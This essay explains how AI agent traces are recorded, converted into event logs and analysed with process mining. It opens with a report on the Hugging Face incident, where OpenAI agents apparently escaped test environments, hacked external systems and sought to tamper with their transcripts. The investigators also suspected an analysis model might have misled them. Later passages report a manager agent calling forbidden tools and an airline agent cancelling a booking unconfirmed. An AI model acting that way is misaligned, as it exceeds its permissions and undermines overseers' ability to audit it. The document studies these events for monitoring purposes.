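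The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that took the investigators some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. Results also varied with the search criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches found around 50%. Wijk and colleagues believe that a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

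They never learned why a large share of the runs ended together around the start of 12 July. They also couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They give 26 June as the formal start of the period but say that virtually all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should also ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Perfect transcripts of the attack wouldn't answer that, because the evidence is in the records of the model's training.

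A record also prevents nothing if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that the company discovered it was responsible for the breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked. OpenAI's incident report includes a plan to increase monitoring of its models' reasoning.

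### The price of recording everything

The investigation is a good argument for saving everything, because a developer can't recover a missing field later and can ignore any that turn out to be unneeded. An engineer choosing fields in June had no particular reason to expect that in August somebody would need the time of every action.

But a full trace also gathers sensitive material in one place. It may include customers' details, passwords and access keys. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent found a private key in some logs. Stored runs can also attract attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and tagged 89 as hoping to find task solutions or other agents' saved runs. The investigators didn't check these tags carefully, but some agents did express that hope in their reasoning.

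European data protection law also requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it no longer than necessary. Possible future use is therefore a weak justification for storing every complaint in full.

Private details deleted from an agent's final answer may remain in the messages between agents. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe CapChain, which checks these messages against rules about who may use which data for what purpose. It removes forbidden fields and records the decision. A trace that saved each message before this check would still contain the forbidden fields.

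The size of a trace depends heavily on how a developer saves the model calls, because each call repeats the earlier text. If every step adds *k* tokens, a run of *n* calls produces *kn* tokens of new text, but saving the full input of every call takes *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For a thousand calls that each add a thousand tokens, that is about 500 million tokens instead of one million, or 2 gigabytes instead of 4 megabytes at four bytes a token. A recorder can avoid nearly all of this duplication by saving each message once and referring to it afterwards.

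Reading transcripts may cost more than storing them. The $400,000 in credits comes to about $300 for each transcript in the Hugging Face investigation, although some of that money paid for the message board and experiments. A transcript of several million tokens, saved without repetition, takes up only tens of megabytes.

Keeping only a random sample of runs saves space but tends to lose rare faults. If a shop's agent makes ten wrong refunds in a month and the shop keeps a random 1% of its traces, the chance of keeping at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. Keeping every run that ends in an error doesn't help if the runs with wrong refunds are all logged as successful.

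Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest recording in more detail once an agent's behaviour looks suspicious. This would record less private data, but the extra detail would start only after the suspicious step. A €100 refund in place of an €80 one may also never look suspicious. For a shop, a more dependable compromise would be to keep a small permanent record of every refund, with its amount, order, policy version and authorisation, and to delete the conversation sooner.

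### Logging under the EU AI Act

European law will soon set minimum logging requirements for some agents. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works once it is in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, require otherwise.

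These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that a law in force since July has delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall into neither group.

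The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 has no list of fields. It doesn't specify whether an agent's log must include tool arguments, permissions or reasoning, whether a provider may keep only a sample of runs, or how to protect the log from the agent itself. European technical standards could fill in some of these details. Until they do, two providers could both claim to comply even if only one has kept enough to show who authorised a decision.

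## Turning traces into event logs

Process mining programs can't work on a trace as it stands. They need an event log, in which each event has a time, a case (the unit it belongs to, such as one order) and an activity (the named kind of step, such as "check policy"). *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) gives the formal version, in which an event is a tuple

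*e* = (*c*, *a*, *t*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ)

with a case *c*, an activity *a*, a time *t* and any number of further attributes *d*. The events that share a case form a sequence, and the log is a multiset of sequences. A multiset can contain the same item several times, so six identical runs count as six.

The standard format for event logs is XES, short for eXtensible Event Stream. An XES file contains a log, which is made up of sequences of events (XES calls each sequence a trace). Agreed extensions define what the common attributes mean. For example, a sequence's name is usually its case identifier, and an event's name is its activity. A file can also include classifiers, which determine when two events count as the same kind of step.

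XES is much more settled than the conventions for agent spans. A task force of the engineering association IEEE released an informal version in 2010, and IEEE made it an official standard in 2016. IEEE (2023) lists a revised edition as the active standard. Wynn, van der Aalst and colleagues, in *The IEEE XES Standard for Process Mining*, name ten tools that support XES and think its shared concepts have mattered more than the file format. But XES only provides places to record the case and the activity. An analyst still has to decide what counts as each, which is the harder part with agents.

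### Converting the refund run

An analyst can turn the eleven spans of the refund run into four events. The first step is to choose the case, which here can be "Run 1". The run dealt with one order in one conversation, so using the run, the conversation or the order as the case would produce the same sequence of events.

Next, the analyst drops or merges spans. The root span (1) can go because it covers the whole run and isn't a step in it. The five model calls would matter for studying costs, but not for studying how the shop handles refunds. The call to the payment service (8) can merge with the refund (7), since the shop treats them as one action. But if the payment service had timed out and the refund tool had called it again, the customer might have received €160, and the merged log would still contain only one refund.

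Naming the activities is easy here because each tool does one thing. The analyst then puts the events in order of their start times:

| Case | Activity | Start | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Look up order | 1.4 s | Order 4417 |
| Run 1 | Check policy | 2.7 s | "Faulty goods" |
| Run 1 | Issue refund | 4.9 s | Order 4417, €80 |
| Run 1 | Notify customer | 6.9 s | "Sent" |

(The start times are seconds from the beginning of the run. They come from the durations of the spans and ignore the 0.2 seconds taken by the agent's own code.)

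End times would give the same order, because no two tool calls overlapped. But some models can request several tools in one response, and the program may then run them at the same time. If the order lookup and the policy check start a few milliseconds apart, the log lists first whichever one the computer happened to start first. An analyst who forgets this will treat runs that differ only in this sequence as two kinds of run, even though the agent made the same decision in both.

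### Ten refund runs

Suppose the shop converts ten runs this way. The log below is invented. L stands for looking up the order, P for checking the policy, R for issuing the refund and N for notifying the customer.

| Variant | Runs |
|---|---|
| L P R N | 6 |
| L R N | 2 |
| L L P R N | 1 |
| L P N | 1 |

These ten cases contain 38 events and four variants, where a variant is a distinct sequence. The table is easier to read than ten traces, but the letters are ambiguous. In L L P R N, the agent may have mistyped the order number or looked up two orders. In L P N, it may have refused a refund correctly or forgotten to issue one. The two L R N runs seem to contain refunds without a policy check, although the agent could have read the policy in an earlier conversation. Finding out requires going back to the traces, so each case in the log should keep the identifier of the trace it came from.

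### Choosing the case

A conversation can cover more than one subject. Suppose the customer receives the €80 and then asks the agent to change the delivery address for another order. If the conversation is the case, the address change follows the refund in the same sequence, and a process model may show it as a normal part of handling refunds. *Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) still uses the whole conversation as the case, which at least preserves the context. Treating each customer message as a separate case would separate the address change from the refund, but it would also split a refund in two whenever the agent had to ask which item was broken.

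The opposite problem arises when one order takes three conversations. On Monday the customer reports the fault, and the agent looks up the order (L), checks the policy (P) and asks for a photograph. On Tuesday the photograph arrives, and the agent looks up the order again and issues the refund (R). On Wednesday the customer asks where the money is, so the agent looks up the order and sends a confirmation (N). If each conversation is a case, the log contains L P, L R and L N, and the agent seems to have skipped the policy check on Tuesday. Treating the order as the case gives the sequence L P L R L N, which shows the policy check before the refund.

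Using the order as the case requires an order number on every event. In the refund trace, the only input to the policy check is "faulty goods". The analyst would have to take the order number from a neighbouring span, which is safe only if the agent is handling a single order.

Parallel work makes it harder to choose what counts as a case. Suppose a customer returns two orders and a coordinating agent starts a separate agent for each. Both agents look up their order (L), check the policy (P) and issue a refund (R), and the coordinating agent then sends one e-mail about both (N). If the whole job is one case, the two agents' six steps can interleave in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways. When only the activities are kept, these reduce to five distinct sequences, from L P R L P R N to L L P P R R N. Ten runs in which both agents behaved exactly the same could therefore produce five variants. Treating each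 order as a case removes this problem, but the e-mail then belongs to two cases. If the analyst copies it into both, the log will show two e-mails where the customer received one.

*A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) uses the established terms "convergence" for the duplicated events and "divergence" for the interleaving of unrelated behaviour. Both distortions come from forcing every event into exactly one case.

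### Object-centric event data

Object-centric event data removes that restriction by letting each event refer to several objects of different types, such as orders, customers, conversations and agents. The e-mail about two refunds is then a single event linked to both orders.

*OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2024) describes the main format for object-centric event logs. The format can record how an object changes, how objects relate to one another, and what part an object played in an event. Logs can be stored as XML, JSON or a small relational database.

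With such a log, the analyst can pick one type of object and unfold the data into ordinary sequences. Unfolding by order gives L P L R L N for the refund that took three days, and unfolding by conversation gives the three short sequences. The analyst can compare the two without converting the traces again. But unfolding brings back the duplicates and the interleaving. Avoiding them requires mining methods that work on the objects directly.

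Fewer tools offer such methods. *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024) counts over ten tools and libraries based on OCEL, while *No AI Without PI!* (2025) counts over 50 vendors of process mining software. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, and Celonis, one of those vendors, uses a similar data model of its own. Still, Vu and colleagues chose plain XES for their agent logs because object-centric data needs adapted or new algorithms. Support is probably more limited because OCEL is newer. Its first version dates from 2020, ten years after that of XES.

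Recording the objects will still take work, even with more time. OpenTelemetry's conventions have a field for the conversation, but a shop would have to add its own field for the order and fill it in on every relevant span. It would also have to choose whether an event for placing an order refers to the order and all its items, or only to the order, which then refers to the items. Both options produce valid files, so two shops could choose differently.

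### Choosing the activities

The refund agent's four tools are convenient to use as activities, but many coding agents do most of their work through one tool, which runs whatever shell command the model writes. If the tool's name is the activity, every sequence is just "run shell command" repeated, and two runs can differ only in length. If the full command is the activity, a label such as `pytest tests/test_cart.py -k refund` may occur only once in the log, and nearly every run will be its own variant.

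Useful labels fall somewhere in between. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares one agent framework that issues raw shell commands with another that has named tools. Its procedure splits each compound command into parts, strips wrappers such as time limits, and drops parts that only change the directory. Fixed rules then assign what remains to 18 labels that both frameworks share. For instance, `cd shop && timeout 60 pytest` would be labeled as a test run. When no rule matches, GPT-5.1 reads the step and picks the label.

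A command's purpose isn't always clear from the command alone. Under the rules in *AgentLens* (2026), reading a file usually counts as exploration, but reading a file that the agent has already edited counts as verification. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) points out that an agent can use the same editing command to write a test that reproduces a bug, to fix the bug, or to write a test of the fix.

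Researchers also disagree about how to classify the step of reproducing a bug. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* treats it as part of locating the bug. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), which sorts steps into 13 types, puts reproduction scripts under validation. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) makes reproduction a separate phase. All three choices are reasonable, since a script that triggers a bug helps to find it and can later confirm the repair. But differences between these studies in how much effort agents put into validation would partly reflect how each study defines it. The researchers could agree on a shared vocabulary, as the OpenTelemetry maintainers have tried to do for spans.

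Another option is to postpone the choice of how detailed the activities should be. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) records several attributes for each action, including the operation, whether the target is a test file, and whether the agent created, edited or deleted anything. An analyst can then combine these into coarse or fine activities, depending on the question.

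### Tool names, system prompts and model-written labels

Even with plain tool names, adding the agent's name to the label can change what an analyst finds. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a calculator application with three agents 290 times on the same formula. One agent was a manager with instructions to delegate calculations and never use the mathematical tools itself. The researchers labelled each activity with both the agent's name and the tool's name, and found that the manager had called the tools directly in most runs. With the tool's name alone, these events would have looked like ordinary additions and divisions.

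Tool names can't distinguish steps in which the model only writes text. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) groups model calls that share a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives to one part of an agent. An application with four such parts gets four groups without any configuration. The refund agent has only one system prompt, so all five of its model calls would fall into the same group. The method also needs the system prompt in the trace, but OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default.

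Semantic Feature Analysis uses these groups to improve the prompts. For each group, it collects the model's outputs from successful and failed runs. A language model rewrites the outputs as plain sentences and looks for features that differ between the two, such as who did what and under which condition. A decision tree then ranks the features by how well they separate success from failure. A second model turns the result into extra instructions for that group's prompt.

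This raised scores by an average of 12.4 percentage points over the unmodified agents across four benchmarks and three budgets (95% confidence interval: 6.9 to 17.9). David and colleagues also compared it with MIPROv2, which searches for a better prompt by repeatedly running the agent with candidate instructions. The average difference was too small to distinguish from chance. MIPROv2 did better at every budget on HoVer, a benchmark that tests whether an agent finds the right documents. Semantic Feature Analysis did best on GAIA, a set of research tasks where each run is slow and costs about 22 cents.

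These gains are weak evidence that the features explain the failures. David and colleagues designed a check to skip any group whose decision tree predicted failures poorly on runs it hadn't seen. In a test with one model, their results were 5.9 points better on average without the check, so instructions based on poor explanations evidently helped too. They also didn't repeat the analysis on a fresh sample of runs, so nobody knows if it would find the same features again.

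The third option is to have a language model label activities by their meaning. Anyone who has only the text of a conversation may have little choice. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write one list of labels and apply it to every turn. A model can recognise that "What is your reservation code?" and "Could you give me the booking reference?" are the same step. It can also make mistakes that a fixed rule wouldn't, and its labels may change when its provider updates it. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) therefore uses rule-based labels for its main analyses and stores model-written tags separately.

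### How label errors spread

One wrong label affects more than one event, because process mining mostly analyses the order of events. If the labeller labels P as L in the sequence L P R N, the sequence becomes L L R N, and the events before and after the mistake both have a false neighbour.

Small error rates also add up over a run. Suppose a labeller is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A refund run of four steps then has a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of being labelled entirely correctly. Coding agents take more steps: the 1,794 runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026) contain over 63,000, or about 35 each. For a run of 35 steps, the chance falls to 0.95³⁵, or 17%. The other 83% would have at least one mislabelled step, and many would show up as variants that no agent followed.

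Independent mistakes tend to produce rare variants, which an analyst can set aside. A mistake that the labeller makes consistently is harder to notice. Suppose it labels the policy check as an order lookup in two of the six L P R N runs, perhaps because the model worded the request differently. The log then shows four refunds without a policy check instead of two. The resulting variant, L L R N, is also plausible, because an agent could retry a lookup and then skip the policy check. Collecting more runs won't help, because the same mistake will recur in them.

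The most reliable remedy is human review, which is slow. For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for where errors began and how they developed, and two people then reviewed every run in full. The reviewers' Cohen's kappa was between 0.78 and 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Few companies would pay two people to read 63,000 steps every month, but a company could check a random sample and report the error rate for each label separately, since a labeller that is 95% accurate overall may still get most policy checks wrong.

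### COMPASS

Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth (2025), in *COMPASS*, tried the whole procedure on a working agent, from recorded runs to a changed prompt. Their method has five phases:

1. Choose a question about the agent, a measure of performance and a set of test tasks.
2. Run the agent on the tasks and record and score each run.
3. Convert the runs into an event log.
4. Discover process models from the log and look for unwanted behaviour.
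5. Turn the findings into guidelines and add them to the agent's prompt.

The agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, answered questions about the semiconductor industry from a database of 33,755 facts. It had three tools: *search* found the identifier of a company or other entity, *describe* listed the facts about it, and *query* ran a query in SPARQL, a language for this kind of database. The agent attempted each of the 69 test questions ten times, giving 690 runs for each version of the prompt.

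This setting avoids most of the difficulties above because each case was one attempt at one question and the three tool names worked well as activities. However, the researchers first divided the runs into successes and failures according to the agent's own assessment, which may be wrong.

The agent wrote a query straight after a search, without first calling *describe*, more often in failed runs than in successful ones (14% against 9%). Dorsch and colleagues added rules against this to the prompt and told the agent that it had at most ten steps. These premature queries fell from 10% to 5%. The runs became slightly more consistent, with the average standard deviation falling from 3.3% to 3.0%, but the standard deviation fell for only 24 of the 69 questions. The agent rated 65% of its runs as successful, down from 69%.

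For the next version, the researchers also scored the answers against reference answers. Runs that alternated between exploring the database and querying it did better, so the researchers added advice to alternate. In the first round, though, they had treated switching between *search* and *query* as a sign of guessing. Tool names alone don't show whether an agent is guessing again after a bad query or has learned something from it.

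The table gives the average F1 score, which is 1 when an answer contains everything it should and nothing else. A "hop" is one link the agent has to follow in the database.

| Question type | Original prompt | With restrictions | With advice to alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two hops | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three hops | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Four hops | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

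Both new prompts improved the scores except on the four-hop questions, where the researchers suspect that the fixed steps made the agent too rigid. They found the patterns and tested the new prompts on the same 69 questions, so the gains on new questions could be smaller. They also didn't compare the new prompts with one that an engineer had improved after reading a few dozen runs. An engineer might well have noticed the premature queries without an event log.

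## Discovering how an agent behaves across many runs

In process discovery, an algorithm turns an event log into a model of the process. The simplest model is the directly-follows graph. Each activity is a node, and each arrow shows how often one activity immediately followed another in the same case. In *Foundations of Process Discovery*, Van der Aalst describes it as the baseline approach in most commercial process mining tools.

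An analyst can build the graph for the ten refund runs by hand. (L is the order lookup, P the policy check, R the refund and N the notification.) Each of the four variants contributes its neighbouring pairs, once for every run that followed it:

| Arrow | L P R N (6 runs) | L R N (2 runs) | L L P R N (1 run) | L P N (1 run) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L → P | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| L → R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
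| L → L | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P → R | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| P → N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R → N | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Two arrows lead into the refund. Seven of the nine refunds came straight after a policy check, and two straight after an order lookup. Somebody who opened one run at random would have a 60% chance of getting L P R N, and might conclude that the agent always checks the policy. If they got L R N instead, they would see the missing check but wouldn't know whether it was a one-off.

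With ten runs, the list of variants shows this just as well. The graph is more useful with hundreds of variants, because four activities can have at most sixteen arrows between them, however many runs the log contains.

### What the arrows leave out

The graph allows paths that none of the ten runs took. It contains L → L, L → R and R → N, so according to the graph, an agent could look up the order twice and then issue a refund without checking the policy. The L → L loop also allows any number of lookups in a row.

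An arrow also records nothing about earlier steps. Suppose a shop adds an identity check, V. In five runs, the agent verifies the customer, looks up the order and issues a refund (V L R). In another five, it skips the check, looks up the order and only sends a message (L N). At a second shop, five unverified customers get refunds (L R) and five verified ones get only a message (V L N). Both logs produce the same graph, with V → L, L → R and L → N occurring five times each, even though every refund at the first shop went to a verified customer and none did at the second.

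Steps that can happen in either sequence cause a different problem: the graph can appear to contain a loop even when no run repeats a step. If the agent looks up the order (L) before checking the policy (P) in five runs and does the reverse in another five, the graph has arrows both ways between L and P.

Van der Aalst (2019), in *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, simulated 10,000 cases of a process with only seven activities, in which payment, confirmation and the sending of information could happen at the same time. The cases fell into 1,159 variants, and the most common variant covered only 96 cases. In the resulting graph, almost every activity had an arrow to almost every other, and there were loops between activities that happened at most once per case.

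Analysts usually simplify such a graph by hiding whatever is rare, but this can make it misleading in new ways. If the shop removes the policy check from its ten-run log and recounts, L → R rises from 2 to 9. Van der Aalst found that most commercial tools skipped the recount to save time, which would leave the arrow at 2, as if hardly any lookups had led to a refund. Hiding rare variants is safer, because the counts are correct for the remaining runs. But if the shop hid every variant with fewer than three runs, only L P R N would remain, and both refunds without a policy check would disappear. Van der Aalst expects rare cases like these to cause most compliance problems.

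Other kinds of model can represent "both, in either order". In a Petri net, tokens mark how far a case has got. One token would sit before the order lookup and another before the policy check, and the refund could happen only when both steps were done. A process tree expresses this with nested blocks: L and P in any order, then R, then N. When van der Aalst ran algorithms for these models on his simulated log, they recovered the original process. That was a favourable test because the log was generated from a tidy design, and an agent's log may not be.

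### Intended and unintended variation

When a discovered model splits into two branches, the developer needs to know whether the agent was supposed to have a choice there. Fournier and colleagues, the IBM researchers who ran a calculator application 290 times, call an intended split a decision point and an accidental one a variation point. They combined three methods to distinguish the two kinds of split.

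A process discovery algorithm first counted how often one tool call followed another. A causal discovery algorithm then used the timing of the calls to estimate which calls depended on others, and marked where runs split. The researchers then stated a split as a rule and asked a language model to search the application's instructions for anything that implied the rule. If the model found something, the split was probably intended.

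The formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, has no parentheses, but the process graph included calls to the tool for evaluating them. The logs showed that the language model had added parentheses around parts of the formula. The causal graph included tool calls the manager was forbidden to make.

The researchers tried the language-model search on one split, where sometimes the calculator agent and sometimes the manager did the addition after a division. The search, run with Llama 3.3 70B, returned an instruction to add after dividing, with the conclusion that it implied the rule. That instruction explains why addition came next, but not why the manager sometimes did it. The output noted that the instruction didn't mention the agents, but it left out another line in the same text that forbade the manager to use tools, so the researchers had to make the connection themselves.

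They then gave the manager an empty list of tools, but it still called some tools. The calculator agent made all the tool calls only after they had also tightened the wording of the task and of the manager's role.

The study calculates how many runs such an analysis needs. If a branch occurs in 1% of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 runs. Only 122 of the 290 runs reached the split after division, so the researchers would have needed 418 more runs to be 95% confident of seeing a branch that rare at the split. They decided they had enough runs for a toy example.

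Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real applications and with more varied inputs. I also think discovery wasn't necessary for the main finding, because a developer who has forbidden the manager to use tools can search the log for manager tool calls. The stray parentheses are a better argument for discovery, because few developers would have thought to search for them.

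### Using the graph to write tests

Lin and colleagues use a directly-follows graph to decide what to test. Their program, AgentEval, can only chat with an agent as a customer would, without access to its tools or instructions. In a few fixed opening sessions, it asks what the agent can do, completes two ordinary requests and repeats an earlier request to check for consistent behavior. A language model then plans further sessions around whatever AgentEval has observed least. Three of the four agents in the study got twelve sessions of up to six turns, and a banking agent got sixteen longer ones.

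Each session is a case. The model labels what the agent did in each turn, such as "request confirmation", and what the user did, such as "confirm". The agent's activities are the nodes of the graph, and the user's actions are the labels on the arrows.

In one session, an airline agent says that a booking can be cancelled, asks the customer to confirm, and cancels it after a "yes". Lin and colleagues call a step like this confirmation a boundary, a point where a correct agent has to check something before it continues. For each node in the graph, AgentEval has a model write tests that disturb the conversation there, for instance by asking for an action before the agent has what it needs. Each test replays any earlier turns needed to reach that node. A separate model then reads the resulting conversation and decides whether the agent passed.

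To see whether the graph helped, the researchers had the same model write up to 50 boundary tests in four ways. The table gives the number of distinct boundaries the tests covered, averaged over five repetitions.

| Agent | Conversations only | Random turns | Summary of the graph | Every node in turn (AgentEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.4 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Retail | 36.2 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 42.6 |
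| Telecom | 38.2 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Banking | 39.0 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 42.4 |

AgentEval has the highest average for every agent, though its lead of 0.6 over "conversations only" for the telecom agent is far smaller than the variation between repetitions. For three of the agents, a summary of the graph did slightly worse than no graph. The benefit therefore seems to come more from making the model visit every node than from the information in the graph.

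Covering more boundaries did not clearly lead to more faults. Across the four agents, AgentEval's boundary tests averaged 8.6 runs with a confirmed fault per repetition. Tests at random turns, which covered the fewest boundaries, averaged 7.8. Some faults were serious. In one, the airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message.

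A third model, with access to the agents' code, audited the verdicts and estimated the false-alarm rate of the boundary tests at 3 to 7%. The actual rate is probably higher, because the same model accepted 81 of AgentEval's reported failures as real, and the researchers could confirm only 43 of them by hand.

Lin and colleagues also planted faults in the agents. On average, AgentEval caught 28 of the 32 faults in the agents' instructions, but only 17 of the 29 in their tools. A tool fault can leave no sign in the conversation, such as when an agent tells the customer that it has refunded €80 but the tool pays out €100.

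The graph doesn't show what the agent should do, either. If an agent never asks for confirmation, its graph will have no node for that step. The researchers also warn that graphs of very open-ended agents may be thin and could offer fewer places to test than the raw conversations.

### Compiling a repeated path

If an agent keeps taking the same path, a developer could turn that path into an ordinary program instead of using a model to work it out each time. El Yadouni and Li (2026) attempt this in *TraceCompiler*. They don't trust directly-follows arrows for this, because one call may follow another without needing anything from it.

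TraceCompiler groups runs that have the same purpose, removes retries and unused lookups, and then traces where the values in each call came from. It makes one call wait for another only if the later call uses a value that could only have come from the earlier one. In the refund run, the €80 in the refund request came from the order lookup, so the refund has to wait for the lookup, even though the policy check came between them. The order number doesn't create a dependency because the customer supplied it.

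The policy check doesn't fit this rule well, because it determined whether the agent should pay the refund, but none of its text appears in the refund request. TraceCompiler has a label for steps that a policy requires, but a person or a model has to identify those steps.

El Yadouni and Li compared the approach with directly-follows methods on synthetic travel dialogues that contained 15,775 known dependencies:

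| Method | Share of proposed links that were real | Share of real links found |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of consecutive calls | 58% | 91% |
| Only the consecutive pairs that recur often | 62% | 84% |
| Tracing values | 93% | 94% |

Nearly half of the pairs were therefore consecutive only by chance. The comparison favours value tracing because it could match values between calls, while the other methods used only the order of the calls. El Yadouni and Li also found that most of the accuracy of this simplified version of their rule came from choosing the most recent possible source. When they chose a source at random, accuracy fell from 93% to 40%.

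They compiled one complete workflow from three runs in a set of simulated apps. In each run the agent requested money through the payment app Venmo. The agent had made 34 calls, about half of them to read documentation, and the compiled version needs 11 if the user is already logged in. A model decides only whether to look for the other person among the user's Venmo friends or phone contacts.

El Yadouni and Li tested the workflow on each of the three runs in turn, allowing it only the search methods seen in the other two. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from the run in which the person was only in the phone contacts, because the other two runs had searched Venmo friends. The workflow stopped there without requesting any money, which is how a payment program should fail. The score doesn't measure the compiler alone, because hand-written rules interpreted the requests and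 replaced the model at the open decision.

TraceCompiler rejected a second task, in which the agent used a to-do list of songs to change a playlist. The exported traces had merged viewing a playlist, adding a song and removing one into a single action. Nobody could tell which change the agent had made, a problem that better logging would have prevented.

Other failures would remain even with better logs. El Yadouni and Li first claimed that the Venmo task needed both ways of finding a person, because the runs had used both. When they executed the workflow, searching the phone contacts worked in all three cases. Traces record the path an agent took but not which other paths would have worked, so a model discovered from traces can't show this either.

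It's also unclear how often compilation would be worthwhile. The researchers tried it on only two of 56 recurring tasks and didn't measure its cost. In the median task, about half of the calls looked removable. But an agent that reads the documentation on every run can adapt when a provider changes its software, while a compiled workflow may keep running and do the wrong thing.

### When nearly every run is different

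Refunds and bookings suit process discovery because a business has already decided roughly how they should go. Coding agents have much more freedom, and a single setting can change how they work through a task. In the 880 Claude Code runs studied in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 31 actions at its low effort setting and 54 at "xHigh". It also switched between types of action 19 times at low effort and about 35 times at xHigh.

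Even two plausible actions at each of 31 steps allow more than two billion sequences. Almost no sequence will occur twice, and a graph of a few hundred runs will have arrows between nearly every pair of actions, so a sceptic can reasonably object that there is no process to discover.

A large number of variants doesn't prove this, since van der Aalst got 1,159 from a process he had designed himself. Exact comparison also exaggerates differences, because it treats two runs as distinct if one contains a single extra action (*GraphACM*, 2026). It can hide differences too, since two refund runs could both be L P R N even if one pays €80 and the other €100. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates tool names from their arguments and hypothesizes that the names vary much less between runs.

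The usual reply to sceptics is that agents follow a process at a coarser level than individual actions. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) took 40 runs from each of three coding agents, sorted their actions into categories and looked for short recurring patterns, which doesn't require whole runs to match. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* used a larger set of 4,000 runs, in which two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, each worked on 500 GitHub issues with four different models.

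The researchers turned each run into a graph in which every distinct action is a node. One set of arrows follows the order of the actions, and another links folders to the files and blocks of code inside them. The graph makes it easy to see when an agent opens a file, backs out to the folder and opens a different file. They then sorted the actions into three phases: locating the bug, patching the code and validating the patch. On one bug, a run of 15 steps became locate, patch, locate, patch, validate. A different model's run took nine steps and became locate, patch. Both runs fixed the bug, but in the second the agent submitted its patch without running any tests.

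When the agents fixed easy bugs, the main shared pattern for all eight pairings of agent and model began with locating the bug, patching it and validating the patch. Successful runs nearly always ended in validation, while failed runs often stopped when the agent was still locating or patching.

Part of this order comes from the labels. The researchers labeled a test run as locating the bug if it came before the first patch and as validation if it came after, so validation can hardly ever come first. The agents were also instructed to work in roughly this order. The discovered process may therefore be largely the developers' plan, although it is still useful to learn when an agent departs from it. The researchers also counted a pattern as shared if it appeared in as few as 30% of a group's runs. Even with three labels, the average run went through more than eight phases, and the longest had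 188.

Coarser labels always make runs look more alike, so a better test is whether the coarse model is useful. The researchers used it to build a monitor that warned SWE-agent during a run if it seemed stuck in a phase, and blocked it from submitting a patch it hadn't validated. On 86 tasks where the agent had repeatedly run into trouble, the share it solved rose by an average of 11.9%.

The warning signs may not carry over to better models, though. Failed runs usually had larger graphs with more loops, but this didn't distinguish failure from success for Claude Sonnet 4, which ran many extra tests even when it succeeded. It was the strongest of the four models, all of which are now old.

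Not all agents have clear phases, either. *Solve Vision with Code* (2026) compared three commercial coding agents on visual puzzles. Claude Code inspected the image, wrote a program, then checked the result, and 56% of its tool calls late in a session were for viewing images. Codex usually wrote the whole program in nearly one pass. Gemini CLI kept measuring the image while it revised its code, so an analysis that assumed Claude Code's three phases would describe it poorly.

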